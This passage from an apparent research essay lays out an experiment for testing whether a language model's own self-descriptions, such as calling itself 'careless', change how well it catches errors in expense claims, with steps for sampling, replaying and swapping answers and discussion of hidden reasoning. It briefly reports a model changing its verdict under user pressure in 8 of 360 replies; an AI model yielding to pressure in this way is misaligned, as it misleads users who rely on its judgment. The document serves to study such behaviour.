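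A simpler problem is that the chosen and ordered essays were different texts. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of them for quality and positivity, and adjusting for those ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice, but ratings can miss differences. A stronger test would replay every essay after both the prompt that offers a choice and the prompt that gives an order, so that only the apparent choice changes. The same swap would work for self-descriptions, with one prompt that asks the model to describe itself and another that orders it to call itself careless.

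### A design that uses the model's own rare statements

An experimenter can narrow the gap by planting self-descriptions that the model really did generate, including the few that contradict its usual account. For the expenses task, the procedure would be:

1. **Sample.** Ask one fixed question, such as "Are you careful or careless with figures?", and collect thousands of short answers at the model's normal settings. If the model calls itself careless once in 1,000 answers, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer, and collecting 20 takes about 20,000. By comparison, 21 identical answers in Huang and Zhang's study could still hide an alternative with a probability of up to 13%.
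2. **Select.** Decide what counts as "careless" before looking at any later behavior, and have a separate reader apply the rule. Keep every answer that qualifies, along with "careful" answers of similar length.
3. **Replay.** Put each answer, unchanged, after the same question in fresh copies of the conversation, then send the expense claims.
4. **Compare.** Run the same test with handwritten versions of both claims.
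5. **Swap the claim.** Edit each sampled answer so that "careless" becomes "careful" or the reverse, and test the edited versions too.

Suppose the catch rate is 62% after sampled "careful" answers and 48% after sampled "careless" ones, a difference of 14 points. If the rates after handwritten answers are 60% and 53%, the difference is only 7 points, so an experiment using handwritten answers would miss half of the effect. In the analysis, each sampled answer counts as one item, however often the experimenter replays it.

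The last step is needed because rare answers differ from common ones in more than the claim they make. A model that calls itself careless may be joking, or may have started playing a character. If the joking answers lower the catch rate just as much after "careless" is changed to "careful", the joke caused the drop rather than the claim. But the edited answers are no longer on-policy, so this check brings back a little of the problem that resampling was meant to solve.

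Some selection bias is unavoidable because resampling works only for claims the model sometimes makes, which favors traits it describes inconsistently. If self-descriptions behave like Huang and Zhang's moral verdicts, which shifted most where the model's own answers were divided, a resampling experiment will overstate the effect for traits the model describes consistently. Resampling may also never produce a statement like "I have no restrictions". A leading question would produce more of these statements, but the experimenter would have to keep the question in the replay, and the results would apply only to conversations that contain it.

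Hidden reasoning causes another problem. It may include a plan to go through the figures slowly, and that plan could produce both the word "careful" and the careful work. Replaying only the visible answer leaves the plan out. Huang and Zhang could not carry over Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden reasoning, which had a median length of 190 tokens. With GPT-6 Astra, they could reattach an encrypted record of the reasoning. On the six accounts where that model was least certain, it changed its verdict under pressure in 8 of 360 replies without the record and in none with it. All eight changes came from three accounts, so the difference could be due to chance. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can replay every self-description with and without the reasoning before it and measure the difference.

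Answers to a fixed question also differ from remarks a model makes during real work. To study those remarks, the experimenter can collect conversations in which the model described itself unprompted, return to the point just before each description, and have the model generate alternatives that leave it out. Comparing what follows the original with what follows the alternatives estimates the statement's effect where the model actually makes it, which is the first term in the equation for the invented model. If that effect is small but the statement still predicts careful work across conversations, users can rely on it as a sign of care, though prompting the model to make it more often won't make the work more careful.
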